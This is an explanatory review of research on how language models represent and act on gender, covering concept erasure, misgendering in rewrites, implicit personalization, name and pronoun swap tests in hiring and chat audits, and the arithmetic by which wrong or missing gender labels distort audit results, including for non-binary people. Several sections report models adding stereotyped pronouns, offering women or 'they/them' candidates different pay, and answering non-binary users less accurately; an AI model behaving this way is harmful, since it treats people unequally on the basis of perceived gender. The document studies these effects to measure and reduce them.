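How much is lost beyond that depends on the method and the model. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that after erasure on BERT, occupation accuracy was about 74% and gender accuracy about 56%. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model, occupation accuracy was 76.3% and gender accuracy about 57%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* also finds that erasure did less damage on more capable models, and suggests that the damage depends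 partly on how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information.

Whether gender prediction falls "close to chance" after erasure also depends on which classifiers are tested. The Obliviator researchers attacked earlier erasure methods with a range of nonlinear classifiers. Against the best of those methods, the classifiers still predicted gender 8 points above chance from BERT's standard values for the biographies, and 14 points above chance from a version of BERT adjusted for predicting occupation. In a test on race and sentiment in tweets, the researchers also found that erasure did more damage when the sample was skewed, so a result depends on how well the erasure data represent the texts a system will later process.

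Simai and colleagues go further, with a proof that covers every possible classifier. They aim for I(C; Z) = 0, where C is the recorded label and Z the erased values, which means that Z contains no information about C. But the proof describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. It also assumes that the label is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is untrue here, as the example of the surgeons shows. The researchers say that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and warn that too little of it can give a false sense of protection.

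Even a perfect result would concern only C. In the invented case of 1,000 people, 14 non-binary people had biographies with "he" or "she". Suppose that 7 of them went by each, and that one of the values left after the erasure is 1 for these 14 people and 0 for the 490 women and 490 men. That value is 1 for 7 of the 497 biographies in each pile, so it doesn't help predict the label, and the erasure passes every test. Yet anyone who reads the value can pick out all 14 non-binary people. The same could happen to transgender people. The researcher fitted the erasure without the 6 people whose biographies use "they", so nothing controls what it does to their values.

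These four erasure studies don't show whether real models behave like this, because all of them sort people's gender into two labels. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran one test with three gender classes, but it was on single words, and the third class was neutral words. To measure what remains for non-binary people, researchers would need texts by or about people who had reported their own gender, which these biographies don't provide.

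### What models do without a gender cue

A label that can be read from a model's internal values does not necessarily affect what the model writes. *ProText* tests the writing directly. For this dataset, 100 people wrote 640 short English texts, each about someone identified by a name, job, title or family role. The texts refer to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text as journalism and as humour.

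When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For people whose description had no strong stereotype, the models tended to use "he". In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman.

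The models also made some gendered texts neutral. They replaced "he" with "they" for a florist and a hairdresser, but the researchers never saw this when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Some of the other errors are more debatable. For example, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" outside a quotation in a text about "Mrs. Thompson". *ProText* counts this as misgendering, although "Mrs." is a gender marker. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested, so the rates may have changed.

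Gender can also influence an answer when the user never mentions it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used GPT-4o to help write pairs of matched conversations. One version contained hints associated with a group, such as hobbies or foods, and the other had neutral remarks in the same places. Both ended by asking for five film recommendations. They measured the size of the difference between the model's internal values in the two versions, and compared it with the change in the share of recommended films that fitted a stereotype of the group.

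Across five models, the correlation for gender hints ranged from −0.16 to 0.69. The 0.87 in the paper's abstract is for hints associated with Asian users and uses a different measure of change. Yan and colleagues also removed the average gender difference from the model's internal values while it was answering. In conversations with both race and gender hints, this lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films from Mistral-7B by 16.9 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. The same change to Llama-3-8B produced no such reduction.

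For Mistral, the signal helps cause the change in recommendations. It is less clear that the signal represents gender. If a user mentions a hobby, the model may recommend films related to it without guessing anything about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a demographic signal from the topics that go with it, and they do not claim that the model first infers who the user is.

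In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) varied style instead of topic. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we", while the other was more direct and used "I". Across four models, the first version tended to get plainer replies, especially for emails and job applications, and GPT-4's replies to it were also less formal. Signing the request with a man's or woman's name had no consistent effect.

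They suggest that models may be using style as a proxy for gender, partly because names and style affect nearby parts of the model's values. The null result for names counts against this, because a woman's name should also have had some effect if the model inferred the user's gender and adjusted its reply. The model could instead be answering a chatty request in a chatty way, although Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. In either case, both women and men who write like this get a plainer draft.

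### Do large models have a richer notion of gender?

Probes with two labels may underestimate what large models encode about gender. The models' training text includes memoirs, interviews and forum posts in which transgender and non-binary people describe their own gender, but a probe cannot find a distinction that is missing from its labels. The probes trained on YouTube transcripts separated five groups fairly well, although they may have been distinguishing individual speakers. A model's internal values may well contain more than two labels can reveal.

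Hafner and colleagues' audit is harder to dismiss in this way, because it didn't use a two-label probe. Drawing on Butler's theory, they looked at which combinations of sex and gender a model treats as sayable. They gave 16 models openings about ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and computed the probability of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term from Indigenous North American cultures.

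In the five largest models of their types, "a man" or "a woman" always came first. Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral, a 47-billion-parameter model from Mistral, paired every characteristic with the conventional gender. Across all 16 models, larger models tended to prefer conventional pairings more strongly (rank correlation 0.89). The researchers also reversed the test, using openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has". Compared with "a man", the transgender and non-binary terms raised the probability of mental illnesses more than the probability of physical ones.

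Accurate statistics would produce some of these results. Most people whom a text would describe by their testosterone are men, so ranking "a man" first does not show that a model equates gender with sex. A comparison with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse", is stronger evidence. Mixtral consistently gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the typical unrelated noun, as if it had not learned that these words describe people. But the cause may be technical, because models split rare words into pieces and multiply the probabilities of the pieces, which can make a word look improbable whatever it means.

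The audit also covered only openly available models from 2024 or earlier, and it tested how they complete sentences, not how they answer questions. A model might complete "The person who has estrogen is" with "a woman" and still give a good explanation of what being non-binary means to the people who use the word. If so, the model has a richer notion of gender, but that notion has little effect on what it writes by default. The added pronouns in *ProText* are consistent with this.

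Studies that directly ask models about non-binary people give the reply limited support. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) includes "non-binary" as a possible answer. In one of its examples, a model reads that Alex was very emotional and that "xe" cried loudly and often, and answers "male". But the test asks for a person's gender identity "based on the pronouns used", so a model could get full marks by learning that "xe" means non-binary. The two-label datasets also treat pronouns as equivalent to identity.

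In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants judged what ChatGPT wrote about non-binary people, women and men. Transgender and non-binary participants found the non-binary portrayals stereotypical, condescending and lacking in nuance. Men and women complained that these portrayals focused on struggles with identity and left out the rest of a person's life. ChatGPT had evidently learned something about non-binary people from its training text, but the people it described did not find its account rich.

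To test the reply properly, researchers would have to train a probe on people's own reports of their gender, with more than two possible answers, and test it on texts by people who weren't in the training data. They would then have to change the values the probe relied on and see whether the model treated those people differently. A high score alone would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose a pronoun.

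## What does an audit with two gender categories measure?

Most auditors cannot inspect or change a model's internal values, so they give it texts, record its outputs and usually sort the results into two groups, women and men. Such an audit can test whether the system responds to gender markers, for example by scoring the same CV differently under "Emma" than under "James", or whether women and men get different results when they submit their own CVs. Researchers call both effects "gender bias", but a system can show one without the other.

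### One pile of CVs, two screening programs

Suppose an employer receives 500 CVs from women and 500 from men, all of whom meet the formal requirements. A program that ignores names and pronouns shortlists everyone except people with a gap of more than a year in their employment. There are 150 women and 50 men with such a gap, perhaps because more of the women took time off to look after children. The program therefore shortlists 70% of the women and 90% of the men. If an auditor swapped the names and pronouns, no decision would change.

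Now suppose the employer uses a program that scores each CV out of 100, adds 5 points for a man's first name and shortlists everyone who reaches 60. Without the bonus, 300 women and 250 men would reach 60. The bonus brings another 50 men up to that score, so the program shortlists 60% of each group. An auditor who compared only those rates would find nothing wrong. Swapping the names would remove the 50 men from the shortlist and add every woman who had scored between 55 and 59.

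The name bonus is unfair to individual applicants even though the totals are equal. Whether the rule about employment gaps is unfair depends on how much a gap matters for the job, which neither test can measure.

Real classifiers can behave like the program that rejects gaps. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from their biographies, a pronoun swap could no longer change anything, but results still differed between women and men. Hiring software may also hide such details on purpose. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a commercial hiring model on real CVs, after a program has masked the personal information. It tests for "adverse impact" by comparing how groups fare, which is possible even when the system never sees a name, but errors in the applicants' gender labels can distort the comparison.

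### The case for swapping markers

A program that reads only CVs has no access to an applicant's gender identity, body or legal sex, so these can affect its decision only through the text. Let f(x) be the program's score for a CV x, and let x′ be the same CV with the name and pronouns changed. Then f(x′) − f(x) is the change's effect on that CV's score. To calculate it, the auditor doesn't need a gender label for the applicant or a theory of what gender is.

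Researchers can't measure this difference so directly with human employers, because an employer who has read one version of a CV can't read the other as if it were new. Instead, researchers send different versions to different employers, or matched pairs of applications to the same employer, and compare averages. A program can score both versions independently. Language models' answers vary by chance, however, so an auditor has to run each version many times.

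There is also a philosophical argument for changing markers. Statisticians often define a cause by imagining an experiment in which someone assigns it at random, but nobody can randomly assign a person's sex. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait. A researcher can, for example, change what an employer believes an applicant's sex to be.

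Their proposal also helps with timing. If sex is the cause, its effects begin at birth and may include an applicant's education and career. Adjusting for them would then remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. If the cause is a perception, it starts when the decision maker first perceives the trait, as Greiner explained in *Timing Is Everything*. The applicant's education and career came earlier, so the researcher can hold them fixed.

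A screening program may not perceive anybody, so the equivalent moment is when it receives the marker. Everything that happened to the applicant before then, including years spent looking after children, counts as background. The approach therefore fits a complaint that an employer treated someone worse for seeming to be a woman. British law allows a person of any sex to make that complaint. The approach doesn't fit a complaint that a rule about employment gaps puts women at a disadvantage.

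### Can gender change while everything else stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex is not the kind of separable input that such methods require. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. A standard causal analysis draws one path directly from sex to admission and another that runs through choice of department. The "direct effect" of sex is the difference that remains when the analyst holds the department fixed.

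This calculation assumes that an analyst can alter one arrow without disturbing the others or changing what "sex" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They argue that mathematics attracting more men, and people expecting it to, is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society, not just an effect of some separate trait. They compare sex with being Catholic. An individual Catholic can reject papal infallibility, but it makes little sense to take the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection out of Catholicism and then measure the effect of what is left.

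Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not discrimination in the sense that worries people, because earlobes have no social meaning. If sex were only a bodily trait, they argue, rejecting someone for it would be no different. Sex discrimination is a special wrong because of the expectations and arrangements that the causal analysis separates from sex.

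They mainly criticize causal diagrams, but add in passing that "most interpretations of the classic audit study" make the same mistake. For example, a reader who sees a two-year gap in a CV may assume that "Emma" was raising a child but that "James" was out of work or ill, so changing the name also changes what the gap suggests. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues similarly that people's perceptions of race and of other relevant features are often "co-constituted", so trying to separate their effects is misguided. If so, moving from traits to perceptions doesn't remove the problem.

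A defender of swap tests can reply that they support the narrower claim that changing these words changed this output. Sen and Wasow (2016) take this approach to race in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. They treat race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate, and they argue that a study can measure the effect of exposure to a single racial cue. If a program penalizes Emma's gap but not James's, a name swap will detect the difference, even if the name is its only cause.

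This reply seems right within its limits. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can alter a feature of one person and watch how a decision maker reacts, but they deny that the reaction isolates the effect of the category. The narrow claim is more useful when a test finds a difference than when it finds none. An employer who learns that first names change scores has good reason to fix the program without settling what gender is, but finding no change wouldn't establish that the program is fair to women, as the rule about employment gaps shows.

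### Six ways to signal the same attribute

An auditor who accepts the narrow claim still has to choose a marker. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, a study from January 2026, tested whether the choice matters. They told seven language models about a user's gender, age or race in three ways, each with two versions:

- an explicit statement, such as "I am" followed by the attribute, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (background instructions that the user normally doesn't see)
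- a first name, placed in either of the same two positions
- an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model imitating one

For men and women, the researchers chose names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in North Carolina's voter records. The earlier conversations did not explicitly mention the user's attributes. The models then answered 1,666 questions on medical, legal and political matters, government benefits, salaries, personal disputes and the truth of health claims. The researchers collected about 10.5 million responses.

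One example shows how unstable a single result can be. Google's Gemma 3 answered "yes" to a health question when it was given no information about the user. When the system prompt stated the user's gender, it answered "yes" only to the non-binary user. When users stated their own gender, it answered "no" to all three. When given a name, it answered "yes" only to the man, and after an earlier conversation it answered "yes" to everyone.

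Over the whole study, the rank correlations between the six methods' results were 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But a high correlation can hide differences between groups. If one group's scores fell by a few points on every question, the questions could stay in nearly the same order, and the correlation would hardly change.

Weeber and colleagues therefore also tested for differences between groups directly, in 24 combinations of eight tasks and three attributes. The number of combinations with a statistically significant difference depended heavily on the marker:

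| How the models learned the attribute | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

These counts cover age and race as well as gender, but the pattern was similar for all three. An auditor who used only names in the system prompt would have reported almost no bias, while one who used only explicit statements would have reported it nearly everywhere. For seven of the nine combinations where real conversations made a difference, no other method found exactly the same differences between groups.

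Weeber and colleagues regard real conversations as the most realistic method, because users leave traces of who they are whenever they chat. They suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request to tailor its answer, which could exaggerate how differently it treats people in ordinary use. But they used only five real conversations per group and did not control the topics, so a difference might come from the topics. Some differences may also be appropriate, since the same symptoms can call for different medical advice for women and men. Weeber and colleagues recommend that researchers use several markers before they make claims about bias. This is sensible, but researchers still won't know which result to believe when the markers disagree.

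### Names in chats and job applications

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used names to examine fairness toward the person using a chatbot, as opposed to people whom a system ranks or selects. They took the first messages of real chats, had the models answer as if the user had a different name, and compared the answers. They used only first messages because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

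The researchers used GPT-4o to rate whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Since answers vary by chance, they subtracted the number of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the number that followed it. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with the average human rating for gender (0.86), but less closely for race.

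Eloundou and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the accuracy or clarity of the answers. For ordinary English requests, harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. In one test, a user asked for "5" projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers depended on the user's name, but when the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

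These results are reassuring only about names. The models received each name as stored background information, which is similar to putting it in the system prompt, the method that produced the fewest differences in Weeber and colleagues' study. ChatGPT often gets names this way, so the test is realistic, but users also reveal their gender in other ways. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups differ in writing style and topics, and that changing a name can't detect the effects of those differences. If more women than men write in the style that got plainer replies in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, women could get plainer drafts even from a chatbot that passes every name test.

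OpenAI still used a two-category name test in its 2026 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.6. The user now gives a name in the chat, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It divides the result by ten because it considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The published figure is an estimate of bias in ordinary use rather than a measurement.

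Audits of hiring have produced less consistent results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants to a school district from their CVs and recorded interviews, and used the ratings to show how to run a swap test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the models it tested modestly favoured women. It also describes a test of ten models in which seven were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. Other work has found a preference for men, and the same paper suggests that the direction may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

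The direction of the bias can even change between questions about the same CV. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) had models act as hiring managers for 120 real CVs under different names. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet most of them offered women less pay, with an overall gap of under 3 cents on the dollar. An audit that covered only hiring or only pay would have missed this reversal. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

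Some apparent gender effects may come from the layout of the test. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the models' preference for options in a certain position, and their tied answers, affected the results as much as demographic markers did. If an auditor always showed the man's CV first, a model that favoured whichever CV came first would seem to favour men. Showing each pair in both orders removes this problem.

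### Adding "they/them"

Gerszberg and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment with 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The models generally rated the "they/them" candidates as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference between them and men when hiring. Llama 2 7B and Mistral offered "they/them" candidates less pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered them more. The largest gap was with Llama 2 7B, where the share of men offered above-average pay was almost 16 percentage points higher than the share of "they/them" candidates. An audit with only two gender categories would have missed all of this, and averaging across the models would have hidden much of it.

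In Weeber and colleagues' study, the models treated non-binary users differently from men, women or both on six of the eight tasks. They more often told non-binary users to seek medical attention and gave them more liberal answers to political questions. When they judged personal disputes and health claims, their accuracy could be more than 5 points lower for non-binary users than for men. These differences appeared mostly with explicit statements of gender and sometimes with earlier conversations, but never with names. Because no first name reliably indicates that someone is non-binary, the researchers used names common to both sexes and relabelled that group "unisex". A name audit with such a third category measures how a model responds to ambiguous names.

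Adding a third category does not always reveal a difference. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate the likeability of a fictional employee called Alex Wilson on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not statistically significant. The test covered one profile and one kind of judgement, and Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are generally free of gender bias. The result is still evidence against assuming that "they" always lowers a model's ratings of someone.

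The most careful experiment with a third category tested human employers. Eames (2024), in *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)*, sent 3,985 pairs of fictional CVs to employers in six American cities. One CV in each pair listed pronouns under the name and the other listed none. Listing "they/them" lowered the rate of positive responses by about 5.4 percentage points. That drop could reflect employers' views of non-binary people, or of anyone who puts pronouns on a CV, which is politically divisive in the United States. To separate these effects, Eames gave some applicants "he/him" or "she/her" to match their names. "They/them" applicants did about 3.6 points worse than this group, so roughly two-thirds of the drop was due to the non-binary signal.

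An audit of a language model needs the same control. Comparing a CV that lists "they/them" with one that lists no pronouns can't separate the effect of the particular pronoun from the effect of listing any pronouns. Gerszberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every candidate in that version of the experiment a pronoun label.

A first name can also keep its effect when "they/them" follows it. *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring* (Eames, 2025) compared applicants who listed "they/them" under men's names with those who listed it under women's names. Employers discriminated similarly against both groups for being non-binary. But they also penalised those with women's names in male-dominated occupations and those with men's names in female-dominated ones, as they did with other applicants. An audit that put all "they/them" applicants in one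 group would miss this penalty.

"They/them" is still a marker, and a model may not associate it with being non-binary. Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that some of their models did not fully capture its meaning. Many non-binary applicants list "she/her", "he/him" or no pronouns, and a swap test can't distinguish their CVs from those of women and men.

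## How far can wrong or missing labels shift an audit's result?

A swap test needs no gender labels, but an auditor who wants to know whether women and men fare equally well with their own CVs must first sort the applicants by gender. If the labels come from a classifier, a list of names or a form with two boxes, some applicants are put in the wrong group, and the auditor ends up comparing selection rates averaged over mixed groups. The effect on the result depends on how many labels are wrong and which applicants are mislabeled.

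### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose an employer's program selects 30% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men. An auditor labels them with a classifier whose recall is 0.50 for women and 0.89 for men, as in Zaman and Garimella's ChatGPT study. The classifier labels everyone, so it labels the women it misses "male" and the men it misses "female." Suppose also that its errors are unrelated to selection within each gender, so the program selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men under either label.

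| Column | Women | Men | Selected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Female" | 500 | 110 | 150 + 44 = 194 | 194/610 = 31.8% |
| "Male" | 500 | 890 | 150 + 356 = 506 | 506/1,390 = 36.4% |

The true gap is 10 percentage points, but the auditor measures 4.6.

The general formula follows from the same arithmetic. Let r_w and r_m be the true selection rates for women and men, a the share of people labelled "female" who are women, and b the share of people labelled "male" who are men. Then

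rate in the "female" column = a r_w + (1 − a) r_m,

rate in the "male" column = b r_m + (1 − b) r_w,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (r_m − r_w).

Here a is 500/610, or 0.82, and b is 890/1,390, or 0.64, so the factor is 0.46. Perfect labels give a factor of 1 and coin flips give 0. As long as the labels are better than coin flips, errors of this kind shrink a gap but never reverse it.

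The factor depends on the mix of women and men in the pool as well as on the classifier. If the same classifier labelled 200 women and 1,800 men, only 100 of the 298 people in the "female" column would be women. The factor would fall to 0.28, and a 10-point gap would appear as 2.8 points. An auditor therefore can't take the factor from a study of another population, even if recall is the same in both.

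Wrong labels can change an audit's verdict by shrinking the measured gap. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb long used in US employment cases, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In the example, women's true rate is 75% of men's, but the measured rate is 87%, so the program would pass. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. With correct labels, the gap would be 4.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), but with the classifier's labels it is only twice its standard error, about the usual minimum for statistical significance.

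An auditor who knew a and b could divide 4.6 by 0.46 and recover the 10 points. Estimating a and b requires knowing the true gender of at least a sample of these applicants, and the correction works only if the errors are unrelated to selection.

When labels are nearly right, correcting for their errors changes the result very little. Using pronouns as labels, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured a gap of 16.5 points between male and female surgeons. If 1.5% of the surgeons in each group belonged in the other, and these errors were unrelated to the classifier's answers, the measured gap would be 0.97 times the true gap, which would be 17 points. Doubts about pronoun labels are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the finding.

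### Errors that follow the outcome

A text classifier's errors are often related to the outcome, because the classifier may rely on the same words as the system under audit. Suppose the employer's software favours CVs about programming, and the classifier treats programming as a sign of a man. Then the women the software selects are the ones the classifier is most likely to label "male".

This example uses the same 2,000 applicants, selection rates and recall. The classifier now labels 240 of the 300 selected women and 260 of the 700 rejected women "male". It labels 10 of the 400 selected men and 100 of the 600 rejected men "female". Of the 610 people labeled "female", 70 were selected (11.5%), compared with 630 of the 1,390 labeled "male" (45.3%). The measured gap is therefore 34 points, while the true gap is 10.

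The error can go the other way for a job where the program is more likely to select CVs that the classifier labels "female". If the "female" column contained 200 of the selected women and 70 of the selected men, its selection rate would be 44.3%, compared with 30.9% for the "male" column. The auditor would conclude that the program selects women at a rate 13 percentage points higher than men, when the rate for men is still 10 points higher. Recall is identical in all three versions of the example, so an auditor cannot work out which version applies from a classifier's published accuracy, even if it is broken down by gender.

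Most of the theory of such errors comes from work on race in lending. US lenders must not discriminate by race, but they may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race. Regulators have therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. They used it in a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Later comparisons on mortgage data, where race is recorded, suggested that the method exaggerates disparities.

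*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained how inferred labels can exaggerate a gap between groups. In one of its invented examples, 70 of 100 people in an advantaged group live in a rich neighbourhood, as do 30 of 100 in a disadvantaged group. The rest live in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. An auditor who assigns each person to the majority group of their neighbourhood will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

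In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group in the rich area, and 30% and 20% in the poor area. The true gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group, because more of its members live in the rich area, but the measured gap is 46 points.

### Counting people as fractions

Chen and colleagues also studied weighting people by probability instead of giving each person one label. If people with a certain proxy value have a 70% chance of being in the advantaged group, each counts as 0.7 of a member of that group and 0.3 of a member of the other. In the example where the lender looks only at the neighbourhood, this weighting gives the right answer, 40 points. When the lender also favours the disadvantaged group, it gives 18.4 points instead of 10, still much closer than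 46.

They proved when weighting works. Let Z be the proxy, Y the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and A the person's true group. In a large sample, the error in the estimated approval rate for group u tends to

−E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where 1{A = u} is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same proxy value, members of the group get approval more or less often than the others. If they do equally well, the error is zero.

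This condition is almost the opposite of the one behind the attenuation formula. It requires that the outcome not depend on the group among people with the same proxy value, though it may depend on the proxy, whereas the formula requires that the outcome depend on gender but not on the label among people of the same gender. Using the wrong method can make the estimate worse. In the first hiring example, if an auditor counted everyone in the "female" column as 82% woman and everyone in the "male" column as 36% woman, the estimated rates would be 34.1% for women and 35.9% for men, a gap of 1.8 points instead of 4.6.

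A program that reads only CVs satisfies the condition for weighting if the proxy is the whole CV, because it treats two applicants with identical CVs the same way whatever their gender. If the auditor knew the true proportion of women among people with each possible CV, weighting would recover the true selection rates exactly. But nearly every CV is unique, so nobody can observe that proportion, and a classifier's estimate of it may be poor. Using only the first name as the proxy is easier, but the condition may then fail, because women and men called Andrea may have different careers.

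Chen and colleagues tried both methods on public mortgage data, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning a single label generally exaggerated the gap, and how much depended strongly on how confident a guess had to be before they used it. Weighting tended to understate the gap.

### How much the labels leave open

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, asked what an auditor can conclude without assuming either condition. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies and another with proxies and the protected attribute, but can't match people across the two. They proved that the auditor generally can't determine the true disparity from such data, however large the datasets are. They therefore compute the narrowest range that contains every disparity consistent with the data, because they consider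 a single estimate "fundamentally spurious".

The first hiring example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the auditor knows how many men and women are in each column and how many people the program selected from it, but not which ones. The "female" column contains 110 men, and the program selected 194 people from it, so at least 84 of those selected must be women, and all 194 might be. The "male" column contains 500 women, and the program selected 506 people from it, so anywhere from 0 to 500 of the women could have been selected. Of the 700 people selected in total, between 84 and 694 could therefore be women, out of 1,000 women, and the rest are men. The data are consistent with any result from a 53-point gap in favour of men to a 69-point gap in favour of women, including no gap.

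With a better classifier, the same reasoning gives a useful answer. If recall were 0.98 for both genders and the errors were unrelated to selection, the program would have selected 302 of 1,000 people in the "female" column and 398 of 1,000 in the "male" column. Each column contains only 20 people of the other gender, so the number of selected women must be between 282 and 322, and the gap is between 5.6 and 13.6 percentage points in favour of men. The auditor could report that the program selects men at a higher rate without assuming anything about which people the classifier got wrong.

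Kallus and colleagues likewise say that, in general, a narrow range from their method can establish that a disparity exists, while a wide one is a reason not to draw conclusions. Their case studies, on mortgage lending and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, also showed that stronger proxies and mild extra assumptions narrow the range. Sampling error widens it, so a real audit of 2,000 people would need somewhat wider limits than these.

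For gender, this suggests that the population matters more than the method. An audit using name tools that reach 98% accuracy on Western academics could support a firm conclusion about a 10-point gap. The same audit would probably be inconclusive for the Chinese names in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, where even the best tool misclassified 43% of the women.

### Equal treatment of guessed groups

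Developers sometimes use guessed labels to correct a system as well as to audit it. They adjust its scores until those for the guessed "female" and "male" groups look the same, and might then claim that the system treats women and men equally. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) proved by counterexample that matching scores across guessed groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the actual groups. They describe this result as folklore for which they could find no precise reference.

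In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size, and each member has a score from 0 to 1. In group A, 80% of the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% between 0.75 and 1. In group B, 60% are between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The best guess from the score alone is "A" for scores up to 0.5 and "B" for higher scores, which is right for 80% of group A and all of group B.

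The developer adds 0.3 to the scores of everyone guessed to be in A and subtracts 0.2 from everyone else's. Both guessed groups now have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so an audit using the guessed labels would find no difference of any kind. But 40% of the real group A and 60% of the real group B are in the lower half of that range. The fifth of group A who were guessed to be in the wrong group have high scores, so A, which started well behind, is now slightly ahead on average.

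Generali Lince and colleagues also proved the reverse failure, in which a rule that equalises the scores when given people's true groups can stop doing so when given guesses. In their example, using guesses puts 25% of one group and 50% of the other in the upper half of the range.

### People without a column

The examples so far assume that everyone is either a woman or a man. Suppose instead that 4,900 women, 4,900 men and 200 non-binary people apply. The program selects 30% of the women, 30% of the men and 10% of the non-binary people. The auditor's only labels are "woman" and "man", and half of the non-binary applicants get each one. Each labeled group then has 5,000 people, of whom the program selected 1,470 + 10 = 1,480, or 29.6%.

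The measured gap is zero, and it would still be zero if the program rejected every non-binary applicant, since both columns would fall to 29.4%. A correction factor wouldn't help, because the difference between the columns doesn't depend on how the program treats non-binary applicants. A more accurate two-label classifier wouldn't help either. Correct labels would clearly show that the program selected 20 non-binary people, when a rate of 30% would have meant 60.

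If the non-binary applicants are split unevenly, their disadvantage appears as a small gap between the "female" and "male" columns. With 150 of them in the "female" column and 50 in the "male" column, the rates are 29.4% and 29.8%. An auditor who noticed this 0.4-point gap would take it for a very slight disadvantage to women.

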